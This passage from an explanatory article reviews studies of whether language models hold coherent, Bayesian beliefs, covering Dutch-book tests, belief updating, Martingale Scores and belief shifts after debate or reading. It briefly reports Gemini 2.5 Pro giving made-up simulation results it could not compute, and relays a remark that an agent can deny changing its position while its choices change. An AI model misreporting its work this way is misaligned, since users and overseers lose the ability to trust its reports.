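A bettor can exploit the second pair by buying the "70%" ticket from the model for 60 cents and selling the model the "75%" ticket for 80 cents. Whenever the "75%" ticket pays out, the "70%" ticket does too, so the bettor is sure to make at least 20 cents.

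The failure rates make the models look worse than these examples do, because the researchers counted any deviation, however small, as a failure. They also drew each answer partly at random, so a model with a fixed belief would fail often if its answers varied by a point or two. In at least one pair, the two wordings aren't equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

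Andrews and Sarkar measured the size of the failures in 15 models. They asked 14 linked questions about a share's next-day return, each in its own session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Forecast accuracy varied much less. Incoherence rose when questions linked two shares or several days, or when the prompt included a news headline about the company. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. A headline may be a good reason to change a forecast, but the 14 answers should still fit together afterwards.

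The best recent models do much better on at least one kind of task. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked about them in separate calls. In one case, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt lists how often each has been right before. One paper, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. By the law of iterated expectation, which Yamin and colleagues tested on medical cases, the model's probability that the plant will close should equal

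P(careful) × P(closes | careful) + P(careless) × P(closes | careless).

The correct values are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model can get all of these numbers wrong and still be coherent if its own answers satisfy the equation. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Other models did worse, especially when the prompt described reliability in words and the claim had several linked parts.

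Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to distinguish unstable answers from inconsistent judgements. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average error. As the wording changed, GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of the incoherence. Gemini's errors varied just as much, but around values other than zero. Only GLM's pattern fits a single coherent belief reported with noise.

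These results are compatible with those of Filbry and colleagues because the tasks were very different. Potash's prompts contained the evidence, so a strong model could reach matching answers by judging that evidence well each time. Filbry's forecasting questions came with no evidence, so each answer had to draw on what the model had learned in training about Taiwan or Donbass. Filbry's models were also older or smaller than the two that did best for Potash. It is not yet known whether today's strongest models would give matching forecasts from memory.

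### Asking in one conversation

Filbry and colleagues then asked the same linked questions one after another in a single conversation. Gemini now failed in 10 per cent of the sets and Gemma in one of the 30. Qwen, the only model without a reasoning mode, also improved. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no common representation that persists across conversations.

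The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The model's first answer was still in the context when it answered the second question. If it had given a statement a probability of 0.7, it only needed to subtract 0.7 from 1 to give a coherent second answer, even if it had picked 0.7 at random. Coherence within one conversation is therefore poor evidence of a stored belief.

The second half goes further than the evidence, because the weights might hold a rough belief that the model reports with some error in each new conversation. Asking each question many times in separate conversations would help to settle this. If the answers averaged 0.7 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation, the individual answers could be noisy reports of one belief. If the averages still didn't add up to 1, repeated asking would not have revealed such a belief.

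A second test would edit the conversation so that the model appears to have given a statement 0.2 instead of its usual 0.7. If the model then gave the negation 0.8, it would be following the transcript, and if it gave 0.3, it would be using its own estimate. Filbry and colleagues didn't try this. A model that followed the transcript could still have something like a belief for the length of that conversation, since the number would guide its later answers, but the belief would come from the context rather than the weights.

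### Updating on new evidence

Coherent answers at one moment don't guarantee correct updating. Suppose a model expects a speaker's favourite author to be Shakespeare with probability 0.6 and Jane Austen with probability 0.4, and considers no one else. The speaker then mentions a preference for social observers. If the model gives that remark a probability of 0.01 from a Shakespeare reader and 0.04 from an Austen reader, its new probability for Austen should be

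(0.4 × 0.04) / (0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.73.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models on 6,460 comparisons of this kind. They used separate instances to obtain the probabilities before the evidence, the probabilities of the evidence, and the probabilities after it. For evidence *x* and two possibilities *c*₁ and *c*₂, their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the expected update,

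log [P(*x* | *c*₁) / P(*x* | *c*₂)],

and the observed one,

log [P(*c*₁ | *x*) / P(*c*₂ | *x*)] − log [P(*c*₁) / P(*c*₂)].

In the example, the expected update towards Austen is log 4, or 1.39. If the model's probability for Austen rose only to 0.55, the observed update would be 0.61, less than half the expected update.

The coefficient rose from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and it correlated closely with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But every model updated too little. In the largest model of each family, the observed updates were about a third to a half of the expected ones. The coefficient doesn't penalise this, because a model that always updated by half the expected amount would get a perfect score of 1. The study covered only models without fine-tuning, and it used the probabilities of text as a stand-in for degrees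 of belief.

Updates that break Bayes' rule can even be more useful than ones that follow it. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut. Models often did better on the task when they used the shortcuts. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. If a model overstates how common a symptom is in some disease, an exact calculation will make the diagnosis wrong too, whereas a direct answer might draw on better information. This makes it harder to say that a model has a single belief state, because the probabilities it supplies for the calculation would not be the best summary of the information it has.

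Filbry and colleagues removed this difficulty by inventing proteins and giving the models every probability they needed. In one case, the correct probability of the leading protein after a single measurement was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. In the simpler version of this task, Gemma with reasoning identified proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. Reasoning also helped in a game of Twenty Questions, where the researchers compared each update with one calculated from the model's own judgements about the animals. Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

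A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method to use, but it could not run a simulation and reported made-up results. It gave one protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct value was 0.261. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266.

Reasoning therefore made the models much better at calculating from the information they were given, but it didn't make their forecasts fit together across conversations. Gemini and Gemma were already using reasoning when they gave the incoherent answers about Taiwan and Donbass. More reasoning may not help either. In Potash's study, the two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and came third.

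### Can training make a model coherent?

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. Over five rounds, the model sees which of three flights the user prefers and can infer how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and stops. One version of Gemma 2 9B learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another learned from the user's true choices. On new cases, the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84 per cent of the time, and the version trained on the user's choices did so 69 per cent of the time. The original model's rate was close to the one in three expected from guessing.

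Training on the assistant's recommendations also changed what the model represented, and probes recovered more accurate beliefs about the user from its activations. When the researchers inserted activations typical of a particular preference, the model's recommendations tended to change when they should and not otherwise, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The version trained on true choices scored 0.52, which is about chance. Inserting a random vector had almost no effect.

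The researchers then fed the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the ideal assistant rose only from 84 to 86 per cent for the first version, but from 69 to 78 per cent for the second. The first version was already choosing almost as well as its beliefs allowed, so most of its remaining errors came from inaccurate beliefs.

This shows that training can improve both a model's belief about a user and how the model uses that belief. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that the same kind of training also improves performance on other tasks. But in the flight task all the evidence is in one conversation, so the results don't show whether the trained model's probabilities for a statement and its negation would add up to 1 if it gave them in separate conversations. Andrews cites more direct evidence from a 2025 study by Chandak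 and colleagues, in which training models to forecast real outcomes also made their forecasts more consistent with each other, although the training didn't target consistency.

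## Can one predict which way a model will change its mind?

Suppose a model puts the chance that a bill will become law at 0.6, and anyone who has used it before knows that it will move to 0.8 after some thought. Its first answer is then a poor guide to what it believes. If the model had good reason to end up at 0.8, it should have started there. A rational agent can expect to change its mind, even by a lot, but the rises and falls it expects must cancel out on average. Researchers can therefore test how a model's probabilities change over time, as well as whether they are consistent at one moment.

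### Why the expected changes cancel out

Say a committee will vote on the bill tomorrow. The model thinks the committee will approve the bill with probability 0.9 if the bill is going to become law, and with probability 0.4 if it isn't. The probability of approval is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. By Bayes' rule, approval would raise the model's belief to 0.54 / 0.70 = 0.771, and rejection would lower it to 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

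0.70 × 0.771 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.6,

which is the belief the model started with. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall would be much bigger.

The same thing happens with any statement *S* and any observation *X*, by the law of total expectation (another name for the law of iterated expectation, which Yamin and colleagues tested on medical cases):

E[P(*S* | *X*)] = Σₓ P(*x*) P(*S* | *x*) = Σₓ P(*S* and *x*) = P(*S*).

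The first expression is the agent's average future belief in *S*. Multiplying the chance of each observation by the belief it would lead to gives the probability that both the observation occurs and *S* is true. Exactly one of the possible observations will occur, so these probabilities add up to the present belief in *S*. Statisticians call this the *Martingale property* because a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

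A single change of mind, however big, can't violate the property. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) includes the converse result that any set of future beliefs averaging to the present one could come from some observation. A model that drops from 0.6 to 0.2 may have learned that the committee rejected the bill. To find a violation, researchers need many changes of mind and some way to predict their direction.

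### The slope of the changes

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the simplest predictor available, the starting belief itself. They recorded beliefs on many questions before and after some reasoning, and fitted a straight line to the changes:

Δ*b* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*b* + error.

Here *b* is the starting belief and Δ*b* is the later belief minus *b*. The *Martingale Score* is the slope *β*₁. If the Martingale property holds, the average change is zero at every starting belief, so the line is flat and the score is zero. One can calculate the score without knowing the right answers.

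Suppose a model considers four questions:

| Starting belief | Final belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | +0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is 0.005. To get the slope, we multiply each starting belief's distance from its average by the matching change's distance from its average, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances of the starting beliefs:

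(0.0165 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0165) / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.038 / 0.2 = 0.19.

An observer who knows only that this model starts at 0.8 can predict a rise of about 0.06. He et al. call this pattern *belief entrenchment*, a tendency to update towards what one already believes, regardless of the evidence. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, so the model moves away from its starting position too easily.

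The slope can't detect every violation. If a model raised all its beliefs by 0.1, the changes would be completely predictable, but the slope would still be zero because every change would be the same size.

### Six models arguing with themselves

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4, all well behind today's models. The questions came from three domains. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For the third domain, the model was given a paper's abstract and reviews and played the official who decides whether a machine-learning conference should accept it.

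The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. They received no special instructions, a prompt to be critical of their existing opinion, or a prompt to argue only for that opinion and never hint at the other side. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability for each step.

With chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. Debate produced a less uniform pattern:

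| Domain | Positive scores, chain of thought | Average | Positive scores, debate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.04 | 6 of 18 | −0.01 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.10 | 17 of 18 | 0.07 |
| Paper review | 15 of 18 | 0.06 | 18 of 18 | 0.14 |

The published averages for chain of thought are 0.037 in forecasting, 0.103 in r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 in paper review. The paper review figure matches the average of the scores' absolute values, but their signed average is 0.057. All three negative scores came from paper review with the prompt to argue only for the existing opinion, which is odd because that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment.

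These slopes are small, but they apply to a single step of reasoning. If a slope of 0.037 held for five steps, a belief that started 0.20 above the level where the line predicts no change would end up 0.24 above it. With a slope of 0.103, it would end up 0.33 above.

With chain of thought, average scores in forecasting followed the expected order, at 0.018 with the critical prompt, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.062 with the one-sided prompt. The order was the same on r/ChangeMyView, but the averages were closer together (0.095, 0.100 and 0.112). Paper review was the exception, with the one-sided prompt producing the lowest average, close to zero. In a regression on all the data, debate reduced entrenchment, even though its average was higher than that of chain of thought in paper review. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, was clearly less entrenched than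 the rest. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests whether models revise conclusions when new information counts against them, also found less confirmation bias in Qwen3-32B when it used extended thinking. Across the study, however, the bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

### Whose beliefs are these?

He and his colleagues say they use the word "belief" loosely, to mean the confidence a model expresses in its output. They chose expressed beliefs because researchers can't yet measure internal ones reliably, and because expressed confidence is what users see.

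The scores may also partly describe how the judge changes its mind, because it is told to give its own probability, as an independent observer, before it reads any of the reasoning and again after each step. Suppose a model announces its conclusion in the first step and spends the next five defending it. If the judge is persuaded gradually, its probabilities will keep moving in the same direction and produce a positive slope, even if the model's own confidence never changed.

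Agreement between judges doesn't rule this out. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, though the two people rated only 20 and 18 problems. The results therefore probably don't depend on a quirk of GPT-4o, but all the judges read the same one-sided arguments, and any of them could have been persuaded in the same gradual way. It would be better to stop the model after each step, ask it for a probability, and see whether its own answers have the same slope.

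### What a score of zero means

A model that never updated would get a perfect score, because every change would be zero and so the slope would be zero too. It would still output 0.6 after reading that the committee had rejected the bill. So although He and colleagues describe a higher score as a sign of weaker responsiveness to new information, a low score is a good sign only if the model also responds to evidence.

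At the other extreme, a model's beliefs could move at random. If a belief of 0.6 were equally likely to move to 0.7 or to 0.5, nobody could predict the direction, and the slope would again be zero on average.

A second test can catch this case. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) also compare how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty the movement removes. If we measure the uncertainty in a belief *b* as *b*(1 − *b*), the Martingale property implies that the average squared change equals the average fall in uncertainty. For the bill, both are 0.069. For the coin-tossing model, the average squared change is 0.01, and the uncertainty falls from 0.24 to an average of 0.23, so a single toss passes. But a model that kept moving back and forth between 0.5 and 0.7 without becoming more certain would fail. The stubborn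 model also passes this test, because both quantities are zero.

### Errors in measuring the belief

Random errors in the judge's ratings also affect the slope. If the judge happens to rate a starting belief too high and its next rating has no such error, the belief will seem to fall. Likewise, a belief first rated too low will seem to rise. The starting rating will therefore help predict the apparent change, even if the model is perfectly rational.

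To see how large this effect is, write the measured starting belief as *b* + *e*, where *b* is now the real belief and *e* is the error, and the measured later belief as *b*′ + *e*′. The measured change is then (*b*′ − *b*) + *e*′ − *e*. The starting error *e* appears in the starting belief with a plus sign and in the change with a minus sign. If the errors are independent of each other and of the real beliefs, and have variance *σ*², the slope for a rational agent is

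−*σ*² / (Var(*b*) + *σ*²).

If the real beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the slope is −0.0025 / 0.0425, or about −0.06. Akke and colleagues derived this formula and checked it on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly. When they added noise to the agent's beliefs, its slope was −0.035, close to the predicted −0.040.

Noise of this kind can't explain the positive scores He and colleagues found. If anything, the true slopes were steeper than the measured ones. It could explain some of the negative scores in forecasting debates, none of which was statistically significant. We can't estimate the size of the effect from the disagreement between judges, because that disagreement can include errors a judge repeats at every step, which cancel out when we calculate the change. Only errors that vary from one step to the next lower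 the slope.

Akke and colleagues correct for the noise by predicting the change from the belief rating one step earlier. That rating has its own error, which is separate from the error in the measured change. With this correction, the simulated agent scored 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

They then applied the corrected test to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to choose chemical and biological experiments over ten rounds. In a typical task, a model looked for the combination of solvent, temperature and other conditions that would give the best yield. After each round it saw the results and reasoned about what to try next. A judge model estimated from that reasoning how likely the model thought each option, such as a particular solvent, was to be in the best combination.

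All five models overreacted. Their slopes were negative at every step even after the correction, and their beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The first results moved their beliefs about three times as far as later ones did. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the names of the chemicals with generic labels or disguised the task completely, so the models' knowledge of chemistry can't explain it. The researchers found the same overreaction when they estimated beliefs from the experiments each model chose instead of from its reasoning. He and colleagues had no comparable check on their judge.

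The two studies therefore found errors in opposite directions. The models studied by He and colleagues received no new evidence while they reasoned, only their own arguments, whereas those in the other study received data after every round. Akke and colleagues suggest that models become entrenched when they have prior knowledge but no data, and overreact when a few noisy results arrive. The comparison is imperfect because the studies also used different models and judges, but a single tendency such as stubbornness would not explain both results.

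### A cautious start can look like entrenchment

A positive slope may also have a more innocent explanation. The average in the Martingale property uses the agent's own probabilities. In the bill example, the model gave committee approval a probability of 0.70. If committees like this one actually approve such bills 90 per cent of the time, the model's belief will usually rise, and an outside observer could learn to predict that. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) states that new data leave an agent's belief in a hypothesis unchanged on average, when the average is taken over the agent's own probabilities. But if the hypothesis is true and the data come from it, the agent's belief in it rises on average.

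Suppose a model gives each of 100 statements a probability of 0.7, and 90 of them are true. It then receives one piece of evidence about each statement, which is favourable with probability 0.8 if the statement is true and 0.2 if it is false. Bayes' rule raises the belief to 0.903 after favourable evidence and lowers it to 0.368 after unfavourable evidence. If 70 of the statements were true, 62 per cent of the evidence would be favourable and the average belief would stay at 0.7. Because 90 are true, 74 per cent is favourable and the average rises to 0.764. If the model is equally underconfident about another 100 statements, rating them at 0.3 when only 10 are true, their average falls to 0.236. The Martingale Score for the 200 statements is 0.32, although the model applied Bayes' rule correctly every time.

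A cautious way of speaking has the same effect. If a model believes a statement with confidence 0.9, but first reports 0.82 and reports 0.9 only after reasoning, its belief will appear to have risen. If all its first reports are only 80 per cent as far from 0.5 as its real beliefs, and its later reports are accurate, the slope is 0.25. Such a model's first reports are inaccurate, but it isn't ignoring evidence.

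Accuracy can help to distinguish caution from entrenchment. Moving further from 0.5 should make a model more accurate if it started out too cautious, and less accurate if it is merely becoming entrenched in its first opinion. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. If events that a model rates at 0.6 happen 60 per cent of the time, its Brier score on them is 0.24. Raising its probability for those events to 0.7 would worsen the score to 0.25.

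In forecasting, the setups with larger Martingale Scores, ignoring the sign, also had worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, the fitted Brier score rises from just below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero to above 0.25 at 0.04. This counts against caution as the whole explanation. But the comparison is between different models and prompts, and a prompt that forbids any mention of the other side could make a model both more predictable and less accurate. Across all the data, the models' updates also tended slightly to move towards the truth, as one would expect if their first beliefs were somewhat too cautious.

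He and colleagues did not establish the link between the two scores in paper review. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as the truth, which is plausible, since two committees reviewing the same papers often disagree. The scores were consistently positive on r/ChangeMyView, but there are no right answers there to compare with. The test is most useful in domains like these, but a positive score is also hardest to interpret there.

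### Continuing a list of coin tosses

Earlier work applied the Martingale property to a more controlled problem. In Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, the models saw a list of data, such as the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin, and continued it. The tosses are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A Bayesian who has seen *n* results should therefore give the next one the same distribution as the one *k* places ahead:

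P(*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *z* | first *n* results) = P(*Z*ₙ₊ₖ = *z* | first *n* results).

If a model makes up the results in between, its prediction, averaged over all the results it might make up, should stay the same.

Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that is halfway through a 100-patient trial and asks a model to fill in the results for the other 50. If the model's average prediction for patient 100 depends on whether it fills in patients 51 to 99 first, it has created apparent knowledge without any new data. They call this an "introspective hallucination".

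They tested six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, on coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short descriptions of patients who did or didn't have a symptom and a disease. They sampled many continuations from each model and calculated two statistics. One measured whether the average result drifted, and the other measured whether later changes were correlated with earlier results, which is similar to what the Martingale Score measures. They compared both statistics with the range a Bayesian reference model would produce.

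On coin tosses, most models stayed within the range for continuations of 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. They left it more often over 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly left the range on the bell curve, as did both models tested on the descriptions of patients. Falck and colleagues also checked how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in the context is not Bayesian.

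The researchers acknowledge that long continuations are a harsh test. A model with a 1 per cent chance of a lapse at each toss has a 22 per cent chance of at least one lapse in 25 tosses and a 63 per cent chance in 100. The researchers therefore relied mainly on short continuations.

A violation might also mean that a model doesn't treat the list as exchangeable. An observer of the earlier two-state source, which could switch at any step, might believe to degree 0.682 that state A will emit the next symbol, but only to degree 0.646 that it will emit the one after. This is rational, because the two beliefs are about different events and the source may switch in between. A model trained on ordinary text, where such switches are common, could reasonably suspect that a coin will change too. It would be wrong about the coin, but it could still be updating correctly given its assumptions. This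 objection doesn't apply to a fixed statement, such as "the bill will become law".

### Answering the same question a hundred times

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test from random numbers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to answer the same question up to 100 times in a row, one letter per line, with all its earlier answers still in the context. Before each new answer, they read the exact probability of every option from the model's next-token probabilities. If *θ*ₙ is this set of probabilities after *n* answers, the Martingale property requires

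E[*θ*ₙ₊ₖ | first *n* answers] = *θ*ₙ.

The model's own answers add no new evidence about the question. On some runs it might pick B four times and become more confident in B, but on others it will pick A and become more confident in A, and across many runs the changes should cancel out.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted considerably over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. They also drifted early in OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B. The 32B model showed a similar pattern when it produced a series of worked solutions to mathematics and science problems instead of single letters.

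Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to include in the prompt a few *seed answers* that the model had given when asked the question separately in the normal way, so that it started with a rough sample of its own opinions. The second was to fine-tune the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. For pairs of positions within the first six answers, training penalised the earlier prediction for differing from the later one, which was held fixed. They proved that if the divergence between two such predictions is below *ε*, the probability they give any answer can differ by at most √(*ε*/2). A divergence of 0.0002 would allow a difference of up to one percentage point.

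Both remedies substantially reduced the drift and worked best together. The effects on accuracy and calibration were more complicated. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and TinyMMLU, a short test of academic knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Method | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | Calibration error | TinyMMLU: accuracy | Calibration error |
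|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once, normally | 78.0% | 0.107 | 61.2% | 0.246 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 46.0% | 0.176 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 61.2% | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 62.2% | 0.157 |

The fine-tuned model with five seeds was better calibrated than the original on both tests and about as accurate. But removing drift doesn't reliably improve calibration. On CommonsenseQA, using five seeds without fine-tuning nearly doubled the calibration error compared with a single answer. Kim and colleagues accept that the Martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian belief, and that their method will stabilise a false belief as readily as a true one.

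They interpret the levelling off as a sign that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it fails to reach immediately. The second row of the table makes this hard to accept. Without seeds, the probabilities levelled off but gave the right answer to only half of the everyday questions, while the same model got 78 per cent right when asked once. If those probabilities were the model's true beliefs, its true beliefs would be much less accurate than its ordinary answers. It seems more likely that the long prompt, with its detailed sampling instructions, made the model worse at the questions.

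The probabilities could also settle even if the model had no belief about the question. After a few answers, a model might ignore the question and copy from its own list, choosing each letter as often as it has appeared so far. After three Bs and one A, it gives B a probability of 0.75. If the next letter is B, the share of Bs rises to 0.8. Otherwise it falls to 0.6. The average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, so the Martingale property holds exactly, even though the model is only continuing a pattern. Kim and colleagues suggest that the probabilities stabilise because the growing list of answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty. Seeding the list with answers that the model would rarely give would show how much it relies on that list.

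## Do a model's beliefs survive conversation, reading and argument?

A long conversation adds evidence to a model's context, but also repetition, pressure and irrelevant text, which should not change its beliefs. Suppose a model gives odds of 99 to 1 that the capital of France is Paris rather than Lyon, and a user says it is Lyon. If people are twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the odds on Paris should fall to 99 to 2, a probability of 0.98. If the user then repeats the claim nine times, the probability should stay at 0.98. A model that treated each repetition as independent evidence would double the odds on Lyon ten times in total, and its probability for Paris would fall to 0.09.

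A single sentence can change a model's answer. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) placed one opinion before questions from the World Values Survey. Models departed from their usual side most often when the opinion opposed it. Some answers also changed when the opinion supported that side, or when the model was shown its own earlier reply to the same question, which gave it no new information.

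### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a set of questions, gave them a task, and asked the same questions again with the added text still in the context. In one task, two models from different developers debated opposite sides. In another, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind, for example by presenting facts or appealing to empathy. Both tasks used moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns.

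The other two tasks involved no deliberate persuasion. In one, models read a text of up to 80,000 words, and in the other they searched the web for material about it. Half of the 14 texts were by conservative authors such as Edmund Burke and half by progressive authors such as Karl Marx. Before and after, the models answered questions about 51 political issues, including gun control and rent control.

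The researchers counted how often a model switched sides. They also tested actions, by asking the model what it would do in a situation or by giving it software tools and a job to finish. These are the percentages that changed, with persuasion by presenting facts:

| Activity | GPT-5: statements | GPT-5: actions | Claude Sonnet 4: statements | Claude Sonnet 4: actions | Grok 4: statements | Grok 4: actions |
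|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 | – | – |
| Persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 | – | – |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

All three models are well behind today's best. GPT-5's figures of 54.7 per cent after debate and 1.7 per cent after research are not directly comparable, because they come from different kinds of question. Reading and research used the same questions, and GPT-5's figure was 13.5 per cent after reading and 1.7 per cent after research. The research software mostly collected short excerpts and summaries, so the models saw much less of each author's own text than they did in the reading test.

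Grok 4 shifted by an average of 27.2 per cent across all 14 texts, though the paper's abstract describes this as the shift after reading texts from the opposing position. Conservative texts changed 34 per cent of Grok's answers and progressive texts changed 20 per cent. Geng and colleagues suggest that conservative texts had more effect because the models started out leaning progressive and so had more room to move the other way.

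Statements and actions didn't always change together. After debate, Claude changed its actions on 40 per cent of items but its statements on 25 per cent. Stated positions changed in the early rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng warns that an agent can deny that its position has changed while making different choices.

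However, the tests of action are a rough guide to belief. In the immigration test, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to decide whether to admit a business traveller whose documents were missing. It refused, and the language model that judged the actions recorded this as support for stricter immigration controls. But a border officer who wanted much more immigration might have refused too. Some of the mismatch between statements and actions could therefore come from the actions chosen for the tests.

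### How much of the change is random?

A model that draws its answers partly at random will sometimes switch sides even when it has read nothing new. If it answers "support" nine times in ten, two of its answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities drift when it just answers one question repeatedly. Geng and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to ask each question twice with nothing in between.

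Geng argues that statistical tests rule out noise. But those tests compare the proportion of changed answers with zero, and random switching would also produce a proportion above zero.

The direction of the changes is better evidence, because reading generally moved a model's stated positions towards the politics of the text, and random switching wouldn't do that. The research task also gives a rough upper limit on the noise. GPT-5 switched on only 1.7 per cent of the political questions after research, so random switching can explain little of the 13.5 per cent after reading. The limit is less helpful for Grok, which switched on 10.8 per cent after research. When Grok rated its agreement from 0 to 100 instead, conservative texts moved its ratings by 37 points on average, but progressive texts moved them by close to zero on average. Many of the answers that changed after progressive texts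 may have changed at random, although real movements in opposite directions would also cancel out.

No such limit exists for debate and persuasion. Still, a model that tossed a coin each time would switch on only half the questions, so random answering probably doesn't explain GPT-5's 54.7 and 72.7 per cent, though it could explain a good part of Claude's 24.9 per cent. The researchers also chose questions on which the models disagreed. If some of those disagreements arose because a model gave a chance answer, that model would tend to return to its usual answer later, whatever happened in the debate.

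### Is a changed opinion a mistake?

In one of the dilemmas, a city must decide whether to let street artists perform in a public square when they have a permit to gather but are still waiting for permits for loudspeakers and projections. A thoughtful person could change sides after ten rounds of argument without being unreliable. Shifts on such questions show that the model's opinion is easy to move, but they can't show that it moved for bad reasons.

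To find out why the models changed their stances, Geng and colleagues removed parts of the texts. For each of ten political topics, they found the sentences closest in meaning to the topic and replaced up to 200 of them with a placeholder. Grok still changed its stance in 83 to 90 per cent of cases after reading the conservative texts. When it read only the relevant sentences, it changed in 77 to 90 per cent. DeepSeek V3.1 changed in no more than 17 per cent of cases in either test. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its content on a particular topic.

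If so, much of Grok's movement is hard to defend as a response to evidence about gun control or rent control. But this method would leave in a sentence about distrust of government, which can be relevant to gun control without resembling it. The prompt also asked each model to summarise the parts that captured the spirit of the document, which may have encouraged it to keep using the author's voice.

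Geng asks which of a model's beliefs should stay fixed and which should change, and leaves the question open. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a standard that doesn't depend on the answer. A model may change its answers often or rarely when challenged, but it shouldn't change confident answers more often than uncertain ones. Pal and colleagues found that GPT-4o mostly defended its confident answers, which fits this standard. A similar test could be applied to the ratings from 0 to 100, by checking whether models mainly changed the opinions they had first held weakly.

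### A secret that nobody wrote down

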